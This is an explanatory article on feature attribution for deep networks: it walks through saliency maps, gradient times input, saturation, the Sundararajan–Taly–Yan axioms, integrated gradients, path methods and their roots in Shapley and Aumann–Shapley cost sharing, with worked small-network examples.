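# Axiomatic attribution and expected gradients: explaining the predictions of deep networks

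## What it means to attribute a prediction to its inputs

Feature attribution divides a single prediction of a machine-learning model among the features of its input, which may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence or the entries in a patient's record. It assigns each feature a number, which is that feature's contribution to the prediction. For instance, a doctor who receives a computer's grading of an eye scan can look at these numbers, usually drawn as a heatmap over the scan, to see which spots on the retina the grade depends on. The models are mostly deep networks, which carry out too many small computations for anyone to follow.

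In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from interpretability and causal effects. A model is interpretable to the extent that a person can predict, audit or change its behaviour from its structure alone. A causal effect is the change in the prediction that would follow if someone intervened on a feature from outside. Attribution is narrower than either, since it only divides a single prediction among the input features. Readers often mistake an attribution for a causal effect, which is sometimes harmful.

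A network can be treated as a function F that takes a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns a score F(x), such as the probability that a photograph shows a camera. An image classifier returns one score per class, and each explanation covers a single score, usually the highest. Inside the network, the numbers pass through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Without a nonlinear function, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum plus a constant.

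The gradient of F is the list of its slopes, ∂F/∂xᵢ, one for each feature. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes all n slopes in one backward pass, so gradients take little computation even for large images.

### The need for a reference case

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x), relative to a second input x′ called the baseline. They use a baseline because people assign blame to a cause by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without that cause.

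Explaining why an electricity bill is high requires another bill to compare it with. Consider a household that used 500 kilowatt-hours this month at $0.30 each and owes $150. Last month it used 300 kilowatt-hours at $0.20 and paid $60, which leaves a difference of $90 to explain. The extra consumption alone would have added $40 and the higher price alone $30. The remaining $20 arises only because both increased, and the arithmetic does not determine how to divide it between them. In the same month a year ago, the household used 500 kilowatt-hours at $0.20, so the difference from that bill is $50, all of it due to the price. The explanation of a network's prediction likewise changes with the reference, and even with the reference fixed, some of the difference may belong to several features jointly.

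The usual baseline for an image classifier is an all-black image, for which the scores are close to zero. The baseline has to be a complete input because the network requires all n numbers, so we can't just leave a feature out. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, points out that this makes black pixels ambiguous, since a black pixel may stand for a missing pixel or be part of a black cat.

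### The gradient as a first answer

In a linear model, F(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, analysts have long used the weights to judge which inputs matter. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended this approach to deep networks. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the network's score at the image. Simonyan et al. took the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, kept the largest of the three colour channels, and drew the result as a "saliency map". The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score the most.

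Knowing how sensitive the score is to each pixel is useful, but it differs from knowing how much each pixel contributed to the score. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of an investor's capital in ten years' time, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums placed in two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so a spare dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000, which reverses the gradient's ranking. (The paper prints the second contribution as $1,000, evidently a slip, since the total requires $10,000.)

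The second calculation multiplies each slope by the value of its feature, and it works for any differentiable model:

attribution to feature i = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

This method is called gradient times input. Unlike a saliency map, it keeps the sign, so evidence against a class is negative. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, used it to improve on saliency maps and described it as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The method therefore implicitly uses an all-zero baseline. For a linear model, the approximation is exact. Sundararajan and colleagues call it a reasonable starting point for deep networks, then show how it fails.

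### Saturation

Their example is a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals 1 − ReLU(1) = 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1 at the input x = 2. Since x is the only feature, it must account for the whole increase of 1. But f has slope 1 only up to x = 1 and is flat after that, so its gradient at x = 2 is 0. Gradient times input therefore gives the feature an attribution of 2 × 0 = 0.

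This flattening of the output is called saturation, and it leaves the gradient at the input near zero even though the feature matters. In the example, all the slope lies between 0 and 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. To account for saturation, integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues later proposed, adds up gradients along the whole path from baseline to input.

One contrived function is weak evidence about working networks, but Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, had already found saturation in a 22-layer image classifier. They took thirty random photographs, multiplied the brightness of every pixel by a factor α, and recorded the score of the top class as α rose from 0 (a black picture) to 1 (the original). The score flattened for all thirty photographs, and for most of them by α = 0.2. The raw scores and the activations of the intermediate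 layers also flattened, so the effect was not due only to the softmax, the final step that converts raw scores into probabilities and necessarily levels off near 1.

They found the same flattening in other networks. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, the flat stretch was short, from about α = 0.9 to 1, but it included the actual input, at α = 1. In a language model, the score for the next word typically varied and then flattened as the preceding words approached full strength. After "the shareholders claimed more", this model gave "than" a probability of 0.53, yet the gradient for "more", the obvious cue, was −0.0009. They guessed that the gradient of an important feature fades only after the network has learned to use the feature well, when the input lies far from the boundary between one answer and another, but they did not test this. If they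 are right, gradients are least informative for the predictions farthest from that boundary.

An image classifier labelled a photograph of a camera "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, yet most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those regions, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. This is fairly good evidence that the gradient had picked out the wrong pixels, but the score may also have stayed high because the remaining pixels were enough without them. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network in which this happens. Its output is the sum of two inputs, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero for each, and setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1. The output drops only when both are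 set to 0. This explanation seems less likely for the photograph, since the whole camera was still in view, but removing the pixels cannot by itself rule it out.

Gradient times input can also attribute too much to a feature. In another example from the same paper, a single unit computes ReLU(x − 10), which equals 0.01 at x = 10.01. The slope jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 10, so the feature receives 10.01, about a thousand times the output. The bias must then receive −10 for the attributions to sum to the output.

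### Why Sundararajan, Taly and Yan turned to axioms

In these small examples, it is easy to see which attribution is right, or at least that a given one is wrong. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 features, and nobody knows the right attribution in advance. A popular test instead alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the score falls, on the assumption that a good method should find the pixels the network relies on most. Sundararajan and colleagues ran such a test in 2016, and integrated gradients did better than plain gradients, but they noted that the altered images often look unnatural.

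By 2017 this worry had become their main argument for a different approach. Suppose the heatmap for the label "dog" highlights the grass, and the score falls when somebody blacks out the grass. The network may use grass to recognise dogs, in which case the model is at fault and the heatmap is correct. But the score may instead fall because the network was never trained on photographs with blacked-out patches. Then the drop is no evidence for the heatmap, and the attribution method may be wrong about the grass. The test gives the same result in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the effects of altered data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method.

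Comparing attributions with human judgement does not help much in evaluating them. One can measure how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object, but pixels outside the box may be useful to the network, as when the leaf under a butterfly helps to identify the butterfly. Ancona and colleagues add that people who judge heatmaps by eye favour those that match their expectations, and may give a lower rating to a method that shows more accurately what the network is doing.

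We can therefore judge attribution methods by axioms, without altering any photographs. We first state the properties that any acceptable attribution should have, then prove that a method has them or find a case in which it does not. For example, if an input and baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature should get a nonzero attribution. In the one-ReLU network, the gradient gives it zero, so the gradient method has a defect however convincing its heatmaps look. Sundararajan and colleagues took their framework from the economics of cost sharing, which studies how to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants. Dividing the $20 left over on the electricity bill is a small example of the same problem.

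They conclude that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the attribution method, which somewhat overstates what it can do. A proof rules out only the defects that the axioms describe, and none of their axioms determines which baseline to use. Sarpong and Commey make the more defensible claim that every method of this kind rests on assumptions, and that users should report them along with the heatmap.

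### Which inputs, and which internal units

So far we have considered only the network's input features and its output score. Other researchers ask which of the network's internal units mattered. The smallest such unit is the neuron, one coordinate of the activations (the numbers a hidden layer computes on the way to the score). *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls attribution to internal units component attribution, to distinguish it from feature attribution. It argues that both rely on the same few techniques, such as gradients and deliberate perturbations, applied to different parts of the system.

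The answers give different information, though. An attribution over pixels may show that the label "car" depends on the wheels without showing whether any one neuron responds to wheels. A neuron's share in a prediction also doesn't show what the neuron represents, which one learns by seeing what activates it across many inputs. A neuron might respond reliably to wheels and still have no effect on the label. Sundararajan and colleagues attributed predictions only to the inputs, and contrasted their work with the large literature on what a specific neuron computes.

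Saturation affects both kinds of question. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) gives an example in which a hidden unit computes y = 2x and the output is y capped at 1. (The paper writes a maximum, but its numbers are correct only for a minimum.) As x increases from the baseline of 0 to the input of 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the entire effect passes through y. But at the input, y is 2, which is above the cap, so the gradient of the output with respect to y is 0, and so is the gradient multiplied by the unit's activation.

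## The axioms, one by one

An axiom for feature attribution is a condition that a method must meet on every network, input and baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues state six axioms. They call Sensitivity(a) and implementation invariance fundamental, and report that most earlier methods violate one or the other. The other four are the dummy axiom, completeness, linearity and symmetry preservation.

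Without axioms, almost any rule counts as an attribution method. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) define an attribution method as any function that takes an input, a baseline and a model and returns a number for each feature. They point out that many such functions do not track importance. Each axiom excludes some of these functions, but the reason may be that they explain badly or only that their numbers do not add up neatly.

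### Sensitivity(a)

*If the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature receives a nonzero attribution.*

The gradient violates this axiom on the one-ReLU network because of saturation, whereas integrated gradients attributes the whole increase of 1 to the feature. The axiom is hard to dispute, because if only one feature changed, nothing else can account for the change in the score.

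Guided backpropagation breaks it for a different reason. This method computes a gradient by the usual backward pass, except that at each ReLU it also discards any negative signal arriving from the layer above. Consider the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

with input (3, 1) and baseline (3, 0). The output is 1 at the input and 2 at the baseline, and only x₂ differs, so x₂ must receive something. But x₂ enters the last unit with a weight of −1, so the signal that reaches the unit ReLU(x₂) is negative and guided backpropagation sets it to zero. The same happens at every input, however much x₂ lowers the score. Deconvolutional networks, an older method with a similar rule, fail in the same way. In a heatmap, evidence against a class can therefore disappear.

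The axiom is a weak requirement, since any nonzero attribution satisfies it, even one with the wrong sign. It also covers only pairs that differ in one feature, whereas a photograph differs from a black image in almost every pixel. For the previous section's capped sum of two inputs, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), a method could give both features zero without breaking the axiom on that pair. Sensitivity(a) is therefore useful for rejecting methods, but passing it is weak evidence in a method's favour. Even so, some popular methods cannot guarantee it. One such approach fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that the network's output may be constant throughout that neighbourhood.

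### The dummy axiom

*If the network's output does not depend on a feature at all, that feature receives zero.*

The dummy axiom has several names. Sundararajan and colleagues call it Sensitivity(b), although it is a separate requirement from Sensitivity(a). The dummy axiom requires zero attribution for a feature that cannot change the prediction, whereas Sensitivity(a) requires nonzero attribution for a feature that did change it. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, call the dummy axiom "sensitivity", so a claim that a method "satisfies sensitivity" may refer to either axiom.

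The gradient satisfies the dummy axiom, because the slope for an unused feature is zero everywhere. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can break it. LRP starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides the amount it receives among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions to its weighted sum. One version, the z⁺ rule, counts only positive contributions. Now take the network

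F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂))

in which the two copies of x₂ always cancel, so the output is just ReLU(x₁). At the input (1, 9) the output is 1. The last unit receives 1 from x₁, 9 from one copy of x₂ and −9 from the other. The z⁺ rule ignores the −9 and divides the score in the ratio 1 to 9, which gives x₁ an attribution of 0.1 and the irrelevant x₂ an attribution of 0.9.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) applies the same trick to VGG19, a large image classifier, with parts of the image disconnected from the score. Extra neurons take signals from the disconnected regions, and their contributions cancel in the next layer. The network's outputs stay the same, but the z⁺ rule moves nearly all the attribution to those regions. The resulting heatmap would mislead anyone trying to find out which parts of the image the network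 uses, so a good explanation should satisfy this axiom.

The dummy axiom rarely applies. A trained image classifier, for example, depends on almost every pixel at least slightly for some inputs. It would be more useful to require a zero attribution whenever a feature makes no difference near the input, but Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that this local version contradicts completeness. Their example is a model with two features that outputs 1 when x₁ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Both features are negative at the baseline. At an input where x₁ is well above 0, the output is flat nearby, so the local version gives both features zero. But the output has risen by 1 from the baseline, so completeness requires the attributions to sum to 1. The gradient is misleading under saturation because it gives these same zeros.

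### Implementation invariance

*If two networks give the same output for every input, their attributions are the same.*

An attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, and this definition doesn't refer to how the network computes the output. Many networks also have more parameters than their function requires, so training from different random starting values can produce different parameters that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for attributions to differ for this reason. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds that, without the axiom, attributions may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure instead of its decisions.

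Methods that use only the gradients of the whole function satisfy the axiom, since equal functions have equal slopes. Methods that send quantities back through the layers by rules of their own may not. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks, the first of which is the one that defeated guided backpropagation:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

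The networks differ only in that f subtracts 1 in the last unit, while g subtracts it in the unit that handles x₁. When x₁ is at least 1, the two formulas agree. When x₁ is below 1, the quantity inside the outer ReLU is zero or negative in both, so both outputs are 0. Both networks output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0), which leaves a difference of 1 to divide between x₁ and x₂.

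Integrated gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1). Both networks are flat for the first half of the line. For the second half, they have a slope of 1 in the first feature and −1 in the second, so the average slopes are ½ and −½. Multiplying these by the changes in the features, 3 and 1, gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 on both networks.

DeepLIFT runs the network on both the baseline and the input and records how much each unit changes. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope of each ReLU with a ratio, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. It then multiplies these ratios backward through the network to the features. In f, the input to the last unit rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its ratio is ½. The two earlier units each have a ratio of 1. So x₁ receives 3 × ½ = 1.5 and x₂ receives −1 × ½ = −0.5.

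In g, the last unit's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its ratio is 1. For the x₁ unit, the input rises from −1 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 2, so its ratio is ⅔. The attributions are therefore 3 × ⅔ = 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

LRP gives the same figures as DeepLIFT if it counts both positive and negative contributions and leaves out the constant. It then divides the last unit's score of 1 in proportion to the contributions, which are 3 and −1 in f and 2 and −1 in g.

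| Method | Attributions on f | Attributions on g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, constants left out | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

The attributions differ because the two networks subtract the 1 at different points. f subtracts it after combining the signals from the two features, so DeepLIFT spreads the effect over both, halving the 3 and the −1. g subtracts it from x₁ before combining the signals, so DeepLIFT assigns the whole effect to x₁, and x₂ keeps its full −1.

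Gradients avoid the problem because they obey the chain rule: the slope of the output with respect to an input is the same whether one computes it directly or through any set of intermediate quantities. Ratios of finite changes do not obey this rule once several features feed the same unit. The ratio of ½ in f describes the last unit when x₁ and x₂ change together. If x₁ alone rose from 0 to 3, the unit's input would rise from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, a ratio of ⅔. DeepLIFT nevertheless applies the ½ to each feature separately. (Sundararajan and colleagues write the failure as an inequality for a single chain of quantities, but there the intermediate change cancels and the two sides are equal. The rule fails only where signals meet.)

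The problem also arises in newer networks. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that LRP's rules for bilinear layers, which multiply two computed quantities, break the axiom even in simplified settings. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as implementation invariant in one table, but f and g are a counterexample. In their main comparison of methods, they more accurately mark it as satisfying the axiom only under certain conditions.

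One objection to implementation invariance is that it discards information. Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, and an attribution that satisfies the axiom cannot reveal the difference. This doesn't matter for questions about inputs, but it matters to anyone studying neurons, and two equivalent networks may not even have corresponding neurons. The axiom also applies only to networks that agree on every possible input. If two classifiers agree on all real photographs but differ on darkened ones, the axiom allows their attributions for the same photograph to differ, even though someone who uses only real photographs would never see the classifiers behave differently.

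### Completeness

*The attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, F(x) − F(x′).*

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) describes completeness as the attributions summing to the output for a given sample. This is exact only when the output at the baseline is zero. The attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 satisfy the axiom, and so do DeepLIFT's 2 and −1. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) notes that occlusion and gradient times input do not. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how much the output falls. For the capped sum at (1, 1), it gives both features zero, which leaves the whole output unexplained.

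Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution, because each attribution is then a share of the rise or fall in the score. This matters when people use the score as a quantity, as when a model sets insurance premiums. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. These percentages would have no clear meaning without completeness.

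Completeness implies Sensitivity(a), given one further condition. Suppose that the input and the baseline differ only in feature i and that their outputs differ. By completeness, the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), which is not zero. If every unchanged feature receives zero, only one term of the sum remains:

aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′) ≠ 0

The proof that completeness implies Sensitivity(a) also requires that unchanged features receive zero attribution, a condition Sundararajan and colleagues do not state. A rule that always gave the whole difference in output to x₁ would be complete, but it would violate Sensitivity(a) by giving x₂ zero even when only x₂ had changed. Integrated gradients meets the condition because it multiplies each average slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for an unchanged feature. Sensitivity(a) does not imply completeness, since doubling all the attributions of integrated gradients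 would preserve Sensitivity(a) but violate completeness.

Of the six axioms, completeness is the most open to the criticism that it is only bookkeeping. It is a single equation that fixes the sum of the attributions, so for a photograph it leaves the division among the pixels almost entirely open. It also forces a method to divide effects that belong to several features jointly. Sarpong and Commey give the example F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½, although changing either feature alone from the baseline leaves the output at 0. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* cites a 2025 result that no attribution to individual features can faithfully explain polynomial functions of correlated inputs, which is an argument for attributing to groups of features instead.

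This criticism overstates what Sundararajan and colleagues claim for completeness. They call it a sanity check that the accounting is comprehensive, and they acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features. The check is useful because if the attributions don't add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, something is missing from the explanation.

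### Linearity

*If a network computes cF₁ + dF₂, its attributions are c times those for F₁ plus d times those for F₂.*

For example, if a bank averages the scores of two credit models, the attributions for the average should be the average of the two models' attributions. Integrated gradients has this property because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, and the same holds for averages. The saliency maps of Simonyan et al. lack it because they take absolute values. If F₁ = x and F₂ = −x, each function's map gives x a value of 1, so the two values add up to 2. But F₁ + F₂ is always zero, so its map gives x a value of 0.

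Linearity is the only one of these axioms that Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep, and they call it reasonable for any attribution method. Much of its appeal is mathematical, since one can choose the attributions for simple functions and add them to get those for complicated functions. It is less closely tied to good explanation. Linearity relates the attributions for different outputs only when one output is a weighted sum of the others, and the probability that a classifier reports is not a weighted sum of its raw scores. Linearity therefore allows the ranking of features to change when a user switches from explaining the raw score to explaining the probability.

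### Symmetry preservation

*Suppose that swapping two features never changes the output. If the features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they receive equal attributions.*

A model that applies a nonlinear function to x₁ + x₂ treats its two features identically, so at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), they should receive equal attributions. A method that changes the features one at a time in a fixed order can break this symmetry axiom. Let F be the smaller of x₁ and x₂. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 first has no effect, and raising x₂ afterwards lifts the output to 1, so x₂ receives all the attribution. The opposite order gives it all to x₁. A reader of either result would wrongly conclude that the model relies on one feature more than the other.

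However, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn stress, the axiom imposes nothing when the two features have different values, and two pixels in an image classifier are rarely interchangeable at all. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that a stronger version, which gives interchangeable features equal attributions whatever their values, conflicts with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom. For example, for F = x₁ + x₂ at the input (3, 1) with a baseline of zero, those three axioms force the attributions 3 and 1, whereas the stronger version would require 2 and 2.

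### Whether the axioms are too strict

Taimeskhanov and Garreau call completeness and the dummy axiom "overly restrictive". Under these two axioms, if a model uses only one feature, that feature receives the whole change in the output and the others receive zero. If linearity is also required, any attribution for a smooth model whose features lie between 0 and 1 equals a gradient multiplied by x − x′, plus a remainder of at most LnM/2. Here n is the number of features, M measures the model's greatest curvature, and L limits how much the attribution can change when the model changes slightly. For a nearly linear model, all methods that satisfy the three axioms therefore give almost the same answer as gradient times input. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that these methods may also have the known faults of gradient times input, such as a tendency to behave like an edge detector.

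This worry matters less for deep networks, because the bound becomes very loose. It grows with the number of features, and a ReLU has all its curvature at the kink. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose smoothing the kinks, but M grows as the smoothed network gets closer to the original. On the one-ReLU network, gradient times input gives 0 and every complete method gives 1, so the two can differ by the entire output.

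Their alternative starts with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, chooses attributions for these, and builds other models by adding them together. In their two-feature example, x₁ receives the model's average output as x₂ varies from 0 to 1 and x₁ stays at its actual value, and x₂ receives the same kind of average over x₁. If the model is F = x₁, x₂ gets an attribution of ½ even though the model ignores it. Choosing different attributions for the box functions leads to other methods, but the example is a good argument for keeping the dummy axiom.

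Sarpong and Commey defend axioms as theorems about a method, which hold on every dataset, while a benchmark result may not. When two methods disagree, a user can check which axioms each one breaks and choose between them openly. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also support the axiomatic approach but doubt that there is a single best method, since no cost-sharing rule has every desirable property. It seems sensible to judge the axioms by what each application needs. An insurer who must justify each part of a premium needs completeness. A doctor looking for the relevant spots on a retina could do without it, but a violation of the dummy axiom would badly mislead them.

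### Shapley's axioms

Several of these conditions are much older than deep learning. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley studied how to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. A game assigns a worth v(S) to every group S of players, and the empty group is worth nothing. Shapley proved that exactly one division satisfies four axioms. In that division, each player receives the average amount they add to the group's worth when they join, taken over all orders in which the players could join one at a time.

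A prediction can be treated as a game in which the features are the players. The worth of a group S is the network's output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values, minus the output at the baseline. Shapley's axioms then correspond to the axioms for networks as follows.

| Shapley's axiom | Requirement | Counterpart for networks |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares sum to the worth of the full group | Completeness |
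| Symmetry | Two players who add the same amount to every group containing neither of them receive equal shares | Symmetry preservation, with a different condition |
| Dummy | A player who adds nothing to any group receives nothing | Dummy axiom, with a different condition |
| Additivity | The shares in the sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each | Linearity |

The list does not include implementation invariance because a game consists only of its worths and has no implementation to ignore. Sensitivity(a) follows from efficiency and dummy. If the input and baseline differ in only one feature, the other features add nothing to any group, so Shapley's dummy axiom gives them zero, which is the condition the earlier proof needed. By efficiency, the feature that changed then receives the whole difference in output.

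The conditions for symmetry and dummy differ because the game includes only inputs in which each feature has either its baseline value or its actual value, while the 2017 versions refer to the function at every input. In the earlier example, the function returns the smaller of x₁ and x₂. With the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), each feature is worth nothing alone in the game and the two together are worth 1, so Shapley's symmetry axiom requires ½ for each. The 2017 axiom does not apply, because the two features have different values in the input. Integrated gradients gives the whole 1 to x₁, because x₁ is smaller and therefore determines the output at every point on the line from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

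## Integrated gradients and the claim that it is unique

Integrated gradients (IG) moves every feature at a steady rate from its baseline value to its actual value and adds up the gradients along the way. The inputs it passes through lie on the straight line from x′ to x. A number α gives the position on this line, from α = 0 at the baseline to α = 1 at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution to feature i as

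IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope of the output in feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the change in that feature from the baseline to the input. Gradient times input has the same form with a baseline of zero, except that it uses the slope at the input instead of the average slope.

This difference handles saturation in the one-ReLU network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. At position α the input is 2α, so the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the whole increase in the output. Gradient times input gave 0.

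The formula also divides the increase in the electricity bill from the first section, where consumption rose from 300 to 500 kilowatt-hours and the price from $0.20 to $0.30. The slope of the bill in consumption is the price, which averages $0.25 along the line, so consumption receives 200 × $0.25 = $50. The slope in price is the consumption, which averages 400, so the price receives $0.10 × 400 = $40. The two add up to the $90 increase. Of this, $20 arose only because both consumption and price increased, and IG gives half of it to each.

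### Why the attributions add up

The proof of completeness treats the output as a function of the position on the line. Let h(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), so that h(0) is the output at the baseline and h(1) the output at the input. By the chain rule, the slope of h is the sum of the slopes of F, each multiplied by the speed at which its feature moves:

h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0) = F(x) − F(x′) on the left, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the sum of the attributions on the right.

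This argument needs F to be smoother than Sundararajan and colleagues assume. They require only that F be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that Cantor's staircase function meets both conditions. It climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so adding up the slopes gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness when F is Lipschitz continuous, meaning there is a limit to how steeply it can rise or fall, and has a gradient at almost every point of the line itself.

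Common networks meet the condition on steepness but can fail the one about the line. The function max(x₁, x₂) has no gradient anywhere on the line x₁ = x₂, so IG is undefined for the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). Software still returns an answer because it usually takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0. A network that computes the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) then yields the attributions (0, 1), while one that uses x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) yields (1, 0). In practice, IG therefore violates both implementation invariance and symmetry preservation in such a case. Ties like this can occur in photographs, because many image classifiers keep only the largest of several neighbouring activations, and over a plain white background these may be equal all along the line.

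### Computing the integral

Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network, so Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with a Riemann sum, the average of the gradients at m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Each point takes one backward pass. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a highly nonlinear translation system took 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the attributions should add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′), and if they do not, the user should increase m. On the one-ReLU network, 20 steps give 0.9 instead of 1, because only nine of the twenty points fall where the slope is 1. With 100 steps the result is 0.98.

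More recently, *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) integrated gradients along learned paths instead of straight lines. On small photographs of birds, the attributions missed the required total by 19.3% with 10 steps, 5.3% with 50 and 1.3% with 200.

The check covers only the total, so it can miss an error that gives one pixel too much and another too little. But a user can run it on every explanation without knowing the correct attributions, which is more than most attribution methods offer.

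### Path methods

Nothing so far explains why all the features should change together. On the electricity bill, one could raise consumption first and then the price. Consumption would then receive 200 × $0.20 = $40 and the price $0.10 × 500 = $50. In the opposite order, consumption would receive $60 and the price $30. Both divisions add up to $90.

Sundararajan and colleagues call a rule of this kind a path method. A path γ gives an input γ(t) for every time t between 0 and 1, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, and the attribution to feature i is

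∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(t)) × dγᵢ/dt dt

Any path method uses only the gradients of the whole function, so it satisfies implementation invariance, linearity and the dummy axiom, as IG does. Completeness follows from the same proof as before, with γ(t) in place of the straight line.

Sundararajan and colleagues add that all path methods satisfy Sensitivity(a), which is true only for monotone paths, on which each feature moves in one direction or stays where it is. They mention monotone paths in their prose but leave the condition out of the formal definition. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, show that the omission has consequences. Consider the model F = x₁(1 − x₂) with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0), so that only x₁ differs and the output rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the path takes a detour:

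(0, 0) → (0, 1) → (1, 1) → (1, 0)

The output stays at 0 while x₂ rises and then while x₁ rises. It climbs to 1 only on the last segment of the path, as x₂ returns to 0. So x₂ receives the entire attribution and x₁ receives none, even though x₁ is the only feature that differs between the start and end of the path.

### Cost sharing and Friedman's theorem

Economists worked out much of this theory before anyone applied it to networks. In a cost-sharing problem, xᵢ is the quantity that participant i demands and F(x) is the cost of meeting all the demands. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. Billera, Heath and Raanan then used this theory to set prices for jointly produced goods, as *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004) recounts. Under Aumann–Shapley pricing, the unit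 price of a good is its marginal cost, averaged as production grows from nothing to the full amount with all goods in fixed proportions. Multiplying this price by the quantity xᵢ gives the IG attribution with a baseline of zero.

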